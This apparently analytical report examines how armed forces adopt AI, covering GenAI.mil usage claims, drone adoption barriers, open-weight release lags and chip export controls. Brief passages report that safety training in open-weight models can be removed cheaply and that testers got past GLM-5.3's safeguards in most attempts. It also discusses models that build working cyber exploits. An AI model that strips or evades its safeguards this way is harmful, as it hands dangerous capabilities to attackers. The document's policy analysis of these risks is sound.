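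A few newer companies have moved beyond pilot projects. Palantir has the main Maven contract, and in 2026 Perennial Autonomy, a drone maker associated with Eric Schmidt, won a contract worth up to $500 million for attack and interceptor drones. The Defense Innovation Unit's record suggests that most new firms are still at the pilot stage.

Private investors are betting that this will change. Anduril raised $2.5 billion in June 2025, at a valuation of $30.5 billion. That was more than the roughly $2 billion the Pentagon obligated through other-transaction production agreements in all of 2024, a figure that excludes standard contracts. Investors also pay for exports and for sales they expect years from now, so funding rounds can't be used to date military milestones. Similar caution applies to company statements. AeroVironment's chief executive told investors in December 2024 that the firm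 was the "poster child" of Replicator, eight months before the programme missed its target.

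## User counts, surveys and interviews on depth of use

The best public evidence of how much armed forces rely on commercial AI comes from GenAI.mil, because Pentagon officials have repeatedly announced its user numbers. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that the number of AI users had risen from 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months. Other official figures suggest a smaller change. About twice as many people had tried GenAI.mil as had tried its main predecessor, and perhaps half a million used AI regularly.

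### Users and daily users

The 1.5 million people Michael described as "using AI every day" were probably everyone who had ever logged in to GenAI.mil. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* quoted his remark, and The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported 1.5 million daily users. Officials had been giving running totals since February, according to DefenseScoop's reports that month and in April (*Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*). Michael's number falls between the total in CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) and the one in a June announcement by the Department of War. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gave the next total in July.

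| Date in 2026 | Count | Description | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 1.1 million | "Unique users" to date | DefenseScoop |
| April | Over 1.2 million | Discrete users | DefenseScoop |
| May | 1.3 million | Users | CDO Magazine |
| June | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
| Late June | Over 1.6 million | Staff who "have used" the portal | Department of War |
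| Early July | Almost 1.7 million | Users | Kelley |

The number of prompts makes the figure of 1.5 million daily users even harder to believe. CDO Magazine reports 57 million prompts by late May, which is about 44 per user since the launch, or roughly two a week. Over some 115 working days, that averages just under 500,000 prompts a day. Even if each person who logged in sent only one prompt that day, the portal would have averaged fewer than 500,000 daily users. Daily use would have had to triple within weeks for Michael's statement to be literally true.

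In September James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said that 1.7 million people "have used" GenAI.mil and that about half a million "power users" seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Those power users are 29% of the people who had tried the portal and about 17% of the Pentagon's three million staff. Mazol didn't define a power user, and the wording sounds like an estimate. The half-million figure is still the most useful of these numbers because it separates regular users from people who logged in once.

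Judging by the May figures, users may not need to send many prompts to count as power users. If 29% of users were already power users by then and had sent 80% of all prompts, they would have averaged about 120 each since the launch, or one per working day, and everyone else about 12. Use may well have grown since, particularly after ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal.

Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more users in a week than Mazol had given for the portal's entire history, which is impossible if both figures are current and count people. Mazol may have been repeating an old total, since the count had reached almost 1.7 million by early July. The larger number could also count log-ins rather than people. Two million people would be about two-thirds of the staff, which seems high for a workforce that includes many mechanics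 and others who rarely sit at a computer.

If half a million near-daily users count as routine use at scale, language models had reached that point by September 2026, about 46 months after ChatGPT's release. The portal opened 36 months after the release.

Officials also cite the number of agents, AI tools that users set up for particular tasks such as drafting after-action reports. Staff built more than 100,000 within a few weeks in spring 2026. By late May the portal had recorded about 870,000 agent sessions, an average of fewer than nine per agent. Many agents were probably experiments that their makers soon abandoned.

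None of these figures covers combat. Michael said they describe "the average employee", not the forces in US Central Command. In the same talk, Michael claimed that specialists still choose targets "independent of AI" and that AI then helps decide when to strike them. That is hard to reconcile with accounts of Maven proposing targets.

### The starting figure of 80,000

Michael's starting figure is also doubtful. Michael dated the 80,000 users to December 2025, but Mazol dated them to the start of President Trump's second term, almost a year earlier. The number is probably older still. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports that 80,000 people used NIPRGPT, the Air Force's chatbot, in its first three months, which ended in about September 2024.

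By December 2025 more than 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used NIPRGPT, according to an Air Force spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. The choice of baseline changes the growth rate enormously:

| Starting figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1.5 million, June 2026 | 19-fold |
| 700,000 who had tried NIPRGPT | 1.5 million who had tried GenAI.mil | 2.1-fold |
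| 80,000, if they were regular users | 500,000 power users, September 2026 | 6-fold |

The twofold rise is the fairest comparison because both numbers are running totals. Even twofold may be too high, since some people had used only the Army's CamoGPT or another older tool. If Michael's 80,000 were regular users in December, they should be compared with the power users, which gives a sixfold rise.

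Many of GenAI.mil's first users had also used its predecessor, NIPRGPT. The Air Force gave NIPRGPT's users three weeks to move to GenAI.mil or another approved system before it shut NIPRGPT down, and offered no automatic way to export their saved work. If most of them moved to GenAI.mil, they could account for more than half of its first 1.1 million users. GenAI.mil's totals also leave out some people who use AI on other systems. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Army was keeping CamoGPT and a second tool of its own, and that the Coast Guard was still improving a chatbot called Ask Hamilton.

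Gemini was on the portal from the first day, so The Next Web can't be right that its arrival caused the portal's growth after a slow start. Michael says staff already used chatbots at home and lacked them only at work, which is a plausible explanation. But Hegseth had also ordered them to use the portal, and Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, told DefenseScoop in April that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil.

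The pressure continued after people had logged in. One official told Vincent in September that staff could not bring work into the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The aim was to make them learn, which is reasonable, but such a rule makes people enter prompts whether or not the answers are useful. Usage figures from an organisation with such rules are therefore weaker evidence that AI is useful than the same figures from people who could choose freely.

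### Time saved and the quality of the work

The best-known claim about time saved is that AI can cut the work on a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Michael offered this as an example of what an employee might do, without naming a report or saying who had timed it. It is also unclear whether the five hours include checking the draft. If staff spent another 40 hours checking it, the reduction would be about fourfold instead of 40-fold, which would still be large.

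Even if the claimed saving is accurate, it would be small for an organisation of this size. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, according to government auditors cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026). Saving 195 hours on each would free 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 140 full-time staff. AI would need to save time on many more routine tasks to change how the Pentagon works.

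Glassman described a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress and told him about a week later that it was the best they had written in five years. But the team was judging its own work and reporting to the official who had told it to use the portal. Glassman did not identify the report, so outsiders cannot compare it with earlier ones. In its June announcement, the Department of War went further, claiming that staff had cut "many tasks from months to days", but it did not list the tasks.

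Glassman said there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and compared the problem to measuring how much time people saved by moving from typewriters to Microsoft Word. The total effect would be hard to measure, but a trial on one task would be straightforward. The Pentagon could assign similar reports at random to teams with and without the software, record all hours worked, including time spent checking, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing which team wrote them.

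*Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, a study from the Wharton business school's Mack Institute, estimates potential productivity gains of up to 17%. If half a million regular users each gained that much, the total would equal the work of 85,000 people, far more than any saving on reports to Congress. But 17% is the upper end of an estimate, not a measurement of GenAI.mil users' actual gains.

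The Pentagon had published no error rates or other assessment of the portal's output by June, according to The Next Web. When the portal opened, DefenseScoop reported that staff had no comprehensive guides or formal training. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about 3% of the 1.5 million who had used the portal, and others were on a waiting list. Most users were evidently teaching themselves.

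The Next Web argues that errors in job descriptions and draft reports carry fairly little risk because a reviewer can catch them. But the reviewer needs time to check, and a manager who expects a 200-hour report in five hours may not allow much time for review.

One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home matched four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, and it compares whole working environments, including links to email and other software, not just models. The official also complained that they couldn't build agents, although other staff had built more than 100,000. They may have meant agents that can act in other programs, which would be much more useful than a chatbot with saved instructions.

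### The missing survey

Neither the Pentagon nor an outside pollster appears to have published a survey of GenAI.mil's users that gives its sample and questions. Such a survey would be cheap because the Pentagon has a list of its staff, and answers from 1,000 people chosen at random would be enough to estimate the share of regular users to within about three percentage points.

The wording would matter more than the size of the sample. Asking "Have you used GenAI.mil?" would only reproduce the running total of users. "On how many of your last five working days did you use it?" would help separate regular users from people who were just curious. A third question could ask what people do with an answer before they rely on it, which would be better evidence of trust than asking whether they trust AI. The answers would have to be anonymous, because staff whose superiors have ordered them to use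 the software have a reason to say that they do.

A civilian survey cited by Rogelberg shows why surveys should ask about access and trust separately. It was conducted by WalkMe, a company that sells software to help staff use other software. More than half of the workers surveyed had bypassed AI tools and done a task by hand, and only 9% trusted AI with complex tasks. These percentages can't replace a military survey, because WalkMe profits from companies' worries about unused software and soldiers may answer differently from office workers.

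### Steckler's interviews and the eight barriers

Interviews can show why people don't use a tool, which a user count can't. Steckler's 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, combines interviews with his own experience as an Army aviation officer and uses autonomous drones as its main case. The text and notes point to about ten interviewees, including retired general Jack Shanahan, who first led the Pentagon's joint AI centre; two officials who worked on Replicator; a former Shadow drone operator; a Ukrainian soldier; and an executive at a company that builds unmanned ships.

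Steckler does not say how he chose his interviewees or how many of them mentioned each problem. His interviews are good evidence that the barriers exist, but not of how common each one is or which causes the most delay. He sorts the barriers into eight overlapping groups. For each group, the table gives an example from his study and his view of what would happen in a total war against an equally strong enemy.

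| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Marines fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes | More money and talent would help, but not with everything |
| Cultural inertia | Promotions reward officers who avoid failure | Would give way after early resistance |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator's staff had to use the services' existing contracts | Would speed up quickly |
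| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone | Would be among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers lack alternatives to many Chinese parts | The worst shortages would remain |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, flew in 2013 but was not cleared for operations until 2019 | Would be faster, but with a minimum standard |
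| Integration | A warship captain put off installing an AI update during fighting with the Houthis in 2024 | Would stay difficult |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some delay would remain |

Steckler expects a total war to reduce most of the barriers, but by his own account only politics, bureaucracy and eventually culture would largely give way. The interviews can't test this prediction, so it rests mainly on past wars, which give it mixed support. Within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States set up a board to redirect its industry. But it had already spent two years supporting its allies, and it rushed the B-29 bomber into production so early that engine trouble destroyed more of the aircraft than the enemy did.

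American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan waited years for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, despite urgent requests. Neither war threatened the survival of the United States, so these delays don't show that equipment would arrive as slowly in a total war.

Ukraine is the closest modern test of the prediction and fits it fairly well. It cut the time to test and approve an unmanned system from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Yet it depends on Chinese parts, and it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because its software can't replace them. Foreign equipment also took time to put into use. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters, the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently.

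### Barriers for software and for hardware

Industrial barriers mainly affect hardware, and drones face production and operating problems that office chatbots don't. A drone maker needs motors, batteries and workers for every aircraft, and one manufacturer told CNN that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because of the limits on Chinese components. Small drones also have to carry their own computers and batteries, and armies need people to keep the drones from colliding with aircraft or jamming each other's radios.

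Computing capacity may limit the depth of use long after everyone has an account, because users who run agents all day need far more computing power than users who send two prompts a week. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", because neither the Pentagon nor industry has enough computing capacity. The Pentagon was asking Congress for close to $30 billion for 2027 to expand its own. Michael argued that it can't rent all of this capacity from commercial providers, since secret work needs its own isolated cloud.

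The other barriers affect both kinds of technology, though not equally. Language models still produce made-up facts, and realistic tests for military work are hard to design even when they are cheap to run. The Army official leading a major AI project said in 2024 that the service's data was scattered and unlabelled. Human approval slows a lethal weapon much more than a tool that drafts memos. Integration is probably the main obstacle for GenAI.mil, judging by the complaints about email and other software. Steckler studied autonomous drones, which he considers among the hardest cases, so his list probably overstates how slow AI adoption will be for office software.

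Training is also a problem for both. The US Army's new course for small attack drones lasts three weeks, while Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Steckler proposes spreading technical skill through ordinary units, with better rank and pay for drone operators, instead of concentrating it in the Pentagon. He also wants anonymous channels through which soldiers can report systems that don't work. Such channels would have been useful during the Army's long attempt to pair Shadow drones with Apache helicopters, and they could now collect complaints about GenAI.mil, which its user totals don't capture.

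### Which barriers to keep

Steckler would keep testing and human oversight but modernise them, and would also keep minimum standards for what the Pentagon buys. In May 2025 the Pentagon instead cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. Steckler's main argument for testing is that troops given unready equipment either refuse to use it or take greater risks by using it. In Vietnam the military rushed out the M-16 rifle, which often failed the marines who depended on it.

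He accepts full autonomy for some defensive tasks, such as shooting down a missile headed for a city. He wants people to make decisions that involve weighing harm to civilians, partly because handing those decisions to machines could make it easier to start a war. He concedes that the line between attack and defence is often unclear, so he puts most weight on rules that make a particular person accountable for each use of force.

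Testing can delay the first contract or mission and still lead to routine use sooner. The warship captain already had access to the AI update but did not trust it enough to install it in the middle of a fight, so a faster purchase would not have changed the decision. Better evidence that the update worked might have.

The best counter-example is Ukraine's cheap, simple drones, which soldiers can largely test by using them. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. A chatbot is also cheap to try, but its failures are usually harder to notice than a drone missing a truck. An invented number in a report to Congress, for example, can pass through several offices without anyone noticing. The Pentagon would therefore have to check a chatbot's answers systematically to know how often they are wrong.

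## What the lags imply for releasing frontier models

Armed forces can take years to make AI part of their ordinary work, but they often get hold of a new model quickly. A PLA unit issued a tender naming DeepSeek's models within about ten weeks of R1's release, and the Pentagon had Gemini 3.5 Flash on the day Google released it. Short lags like these support an argument about release:

1. Once a developer releases a model, any military that wants it can get it.
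2. A military can put the model to use within weeks or months.
3. Nobody can withdraw the model, or prepare for its military use, in so short a time.
4. The model gives the military an important ability that it did not already have.
5. A decision to release a model is therefore close to a decision to give it to the world's armed forces.

### Open weights, interfaces and vetted users

The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can download them on the day of release. After that, the developer can never again monitor all users or withdraw the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users who have the weights can often undo that training. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China estimate that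 this costs a few thousand dollars of computing for GLM-5.3, which Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) announced in August 2026.

The claim about speed is weaker because the PLA's short lags are measured only up to the tender, which doesn't show that anyone used the model. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the think tank CNAS, says that China's best models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. It adds that their energy use and slow responses have so far prevented wide deployment.

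When a developer keeps the weights and serves the model through an interface, a military needs the developer's consent or a way around it, and the developer can close an account at any time. A hostile army also has good reason not to send its plans to an American company's servers. Capabilities leak mainly through distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers. The two House committees report that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect such answers from American models.

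Restricting a model to vetted users lets the developer choose which militaries get it. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. But vetting can't stop another developer from building an equally capable model and publishing the weights, so its value depends largely on how long that takes.

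### How far open models trail the frontier

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

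Their test is lenient toward open models. They resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If it must instead have the higher actual score, the gap rises to six months. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November, so by score alone Kimi was at least five months behind.

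The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, uses a method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task from this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI (2026) scored 35 models using 16 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Given the gap between their scores, GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

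CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap two months later. The table also includes the latest estimate for cyber skills alone, from Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026).

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Best available, January–May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
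| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |

The lag in general ability is probably closer to six to eight months than to four. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, which makes it look better than it is. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro seemed only two months behind. CAISI, by contrast, fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found gaps of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the real frontier may be even further ahead.

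The cyber estimates are harder to reconcile. The House committees write that the assumed six-month American lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. They rely partly on an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits (working attacks on a software flaw). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months after Mythos Preview appeared. Yet a gap of six to seven months, counted back from August, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Both findings can be right if GLM-5.3 has nearly caught up at building exploits but is weaker at other cyber tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours restricted access, so the broader index is the safer guide to overall cyber skills.

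### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner distinguishes between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the most capable model at the time, which always takes an enormous amount of computing to train. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. The first model with that ability may be very expensive, but reproducing the ability gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Toner concludes that governments can't withhold a dangerous ability indefinitely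 without very invasive controls, and should use the time before it spreads to strengthen defences. They can gain more time by slowing wide release a little or by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner.

Toner was writing about terrorists and other malicious users. With an army, defenders also gain whatever time the army takes to turn an available model into a working system:

time to prepare = gap before wide availability + the adversary's migration lag

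For image recognition, the first term was close to zero because researchers published the method at once, so the military accounted for all five years before Maven's first mission. For a language model in 2026, the first term is about six to eight months. A PLA unit that signed a contract as soon as it issued its tender, and waited six months for delivery, would add about eight more, for a total of 14 to 16 months. If the PLA cut its lag to two months, defenders would have eight to ten. As military lags shrink, more of the warning time has to come from how developers release their models.

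Many defences take longer than that. The Defense Innovation Unit needs roughly 18 to 30 months to turn a company's proposal into a finished prototype, so a defence that required new equipment would probably arrive too late. Software repairs are quicker. The defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software while Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos Preview.

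After defenders find a flaw, they must still write a fix and get it to users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes revealed where the flaws were. Defenders could therefore waste much of the buffer if they find flaws quickly but deliver fixes slowly.

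The sum also holds only if the adversary has to wait for open weights. A country with its own leading AI companies might use their unreleased models, which could make the first term much shorter. Toner warns that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders almost no buffer.

### Licences, vetting and staged release

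Meta's licence banned military use of Llama, and PLA researchers built ChatBIT from it anyway. American agencies, which had to respect the licence, waited until Meta gave them permission in November 2024. The ban therefore probably delayed friendly forces more than hostile ones. Such a ban might still deter contractors that do business where courts would enforce it. But many leading open models no longer have one. Edwards and Emberson's data list GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as having unrestricted licences.

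Vetting has more effect because the developer can refuse access before anyone uses the model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills. The fraudulent accounts that the House committees describe show how hard it is to check identities on a service with millions of users. A developer could check each organisation properly in a programme of a few hundred, but would still have to trust approved customers not to misuse the answers.

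Staged release gives some users a model before everyone else. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. The model's safeguards were weak even after the delay. Fasano and colleagues later got past them in 64 to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques in simulated tests. CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September, when it was too late to recall the weights.

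Government testers can work faster. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as not yet released, so the two institutes had at least a preliminary answer within eleven days. They found Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. A two-week delay would add little to a buffer of several months, so the best reason for one is that a bad test result could persuade the developer to keep the weights private.

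### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

Governments can also ask to see a model before its release. CAISI has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on this basis since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on 2 June 2026. Under its voluntary framework, developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Just Security noted that the order disclaimed mandatory licensing and cited no law that would have permitted it.

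Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Such a ban can force a complete withdrawal if a company cannot quickly verify every user's nationality. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days.

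OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). It released the model to the public in early July. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported.

The government reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner 2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether developers may share them with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could hamper Britain's institute, which measures open models against the best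 American ones.

The June withdrawal showed how much control a government has over a closed model. Washington could not have recalled GLM-5.3 in the same way. But a 19-day withdrawal would barely delay a foreign army that needs two months to write a tender. The withdrawal probably affected ordinary foreign customers most, including those in allied countries.

Early access can also make the migration lag negative. If a military laboratory tests a model 30 days before its public release, the lag to military research use is −30 days. The Pentagon could also begin security approval during that month. If approval takes three to six months, as the Navy officer Courtney estimates, it would then finish two to five months after release.

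This would happen only if the Pentagon also had early access. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and its civilian safety tests don't count as a military milestone. Because the framework is secret, an outsider could record a lag of zero for a model that a military laboratory had been using for a month. Secrecy also hides a possible conflict of interest, because the government decides whether a model is safe to release and, as a customer, benefits from having it before anyone else.

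The framework does not yet cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It therefore leaves out the form of release for which the argument about military access is strongest. Including them would have a limited effect, since most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies that American officials can't compel to take part.

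### The case for openness

Withholding a model achieves little if rivals already have something as good. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored about 141 on the index that Edwards and Emberson use, while a Qwen model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier scored about 146. The PLA could already download the higher-scoring model, so OpenAI's release probably added little to the PLA's abilities.

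*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that it blocks good uses along with harmful ones. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. A published model has no such physical bottleneck, although training a new frontier model still takes scarce chips.

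Openness can also help defenders. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced cyber tools too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't. Both arguments are plausible, but Papadatos's is stronger for organisations with few technical staff, because they would have the model without the people to use it.

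Allied forces have another reason to want open weights. They can run the model on their own networks without sending data to the developer, and neither the developer nor Washington can switch it off. The events of June 2026 made that advantage much clearer. If American companies keep their best weights private, allies may turn to Chinese models instead. The House committees, which deeply distrust those models, found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. Williams (2026) likewise warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the United States, having bet on frontier models, may be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

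These arguments justify publishing a model that is about as good as the best open one, or perhaps slightly better. They are much weaker for a model at the frontier. In late May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored almost seven points above Kimi K2.6, a gap nearly as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If OpenAI had published GPT-5.5's weights then, every military with enough computers could have had the better model at once, and defenders would have lost the months they had to prepare.

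## What the lags imply for export controls

The United States uses export controls mainly to keep China short of the chips that train and run advanced AI models. China's most capable models come from commercial companies, not the PLA, so a chip control has to slow those companies before it can slow the army. A simple sum shows how much delay that can produce:

total delay = civilian delay + migration lag

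The civilian delay is the time from a capability's first appearance anywhere until a country's own companies match it. The migration lag runs from that point to a stated military milestone. Chip controls lengthen the civilian delay, but they barely affect the time an army spends on tenders, security checks and training.

Chinese companies trail the frontier by about six to eight months in general ability, so the table below starts from a civilian delay of seven months and adds an assumed six months for tighter chip controls.

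| Military milestone | Migration lag | Total delay now | With the control | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model on an existing military system | 1 month | 8 months | 14 months | 75% |
| Delivery of a first prototype | 8 months | 15 months | 21 months | 40% |
| Routine use at scale | 46 months | 53 months | 59 months | 11% |

The one-month lag is hypothetical. The eight-month lag is for a PLA unit that issues a tender after two months and waits another six for delivery. The 46-month lag is the time from ChatGPT's release until about half a million Pentagon staff were using AI almost daily, used here because no comparable PLA figure exists. The export control adds six months in every row, but that delay matters much less to an army that would take 46 months anyway.

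The extra six months are also an assumption. A rough way to turn a chip shortage into a delay is:

delay in years = log(rival's computing advantage) / log(yearly gain in efficiency)

Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A company with a third of its rival's computing power would then be one year behind, and one with a tenth about two years behind. A gap of six to eight months would imply that American companies have only about twice as much computing power as Chinese ones. Their real advantage is probably larger, so Chinese companies must be making up ground in other ways, such as efficient engineering, published research and copying.

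### When a control buys almost nothing

Adding the two delays assumes that an army starts preparing only once its own country has the model. But it can build a network, organise its data and train staff with an older model while it waits. The sum then becomes:

total delay = the longer of civilian delay and preparation time + installation time

If an export control lengthens the civilian delay from seven months to 13, it will not slow a PLA unit that needs 24 months to prepare and one month to install a model. That unit will be ready after 25 months either way. A unit that has already prepared will be ready after 14 months instead of eight.

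Chip controls become more useful as an army gets better at adopting software. The Pentagon could get Gemini 3.5 Flash on its release day because GenAI.mil was already running. The PLA may be moving the same way, as it has requested a network that can run several Chinese models. Once it has such a network, more of its total delay will come from the age of the best model available to it.

An export control also achieves little if an older model is good enough for the task. The PLA has asked for software to translate documents and summarise information, which models could already do reasonably well in 2024. A six-month delay matters more in hacking, where defenders need the time to fix flaws.

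Chip shortages can lengthen the migration lag too, but mainly at the last milestone, because a service for hundreds of thousands of soldiers needs far more chips than the few required for a prototype in one laboratory. CNAS found that slow responses and high energy use are already holding back wide military deployment in China. Export controls may therefore do more to limit how many PLA units use a model than to delay the first unit's use of it.

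### The PLA's requests for American chips

In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick reported that the PLA had published hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware since 2023. Most of the requests they reviewed were for chips to install on site, but several were for time on someone else's computers. They give three examples:

| Date | Hardware | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips | Not stated |
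| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100s | Research on radar and infrared signatures, using DeepSeek and Qwen models |
| July 2025 | A server with Nvidia H20s | A "demonstration and verification system" |

These are small quantities. Ten million core hours would keep about 1,140 processor cores, or perhaps 20 servers, busy for a year. Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers, while a leading AI company trains its models on tens of thousands of chips. Export controls are unlikely to stop purchases this small, because a smuggler could carry the chips in a van. Stopping them might not delay the research much, since Chinese chips can run the same models.

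The PLA's requests for language models are better evidence that chip controls matter. The PLA has sought models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, many of which trained their models on American-designed chips. A chip that helps one of these companies catch up can therefore help the PLA, even if the PLA never has the chip itself.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and doesn't need them to build its forces. An army has good reason to worry that a foreign chip contains a hidden flaw or that the supplier will stop selling it. Many of the tenders McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology. Beijing has also issued guidance meant to limit Chinese AI companies' use of foreign chips, and Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei chips.

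Huang may well be right about weapons, but the tenders show that some PLA laboratories wanted Nvidia chips for research. Nvidia also has an interest in selling to China. The main weakness of his argument is that it covers only the chips the PLA uses itself. Even if the PLA refused every American chip, it could still benefit from the ones that DeepSeek and Alibaba use.

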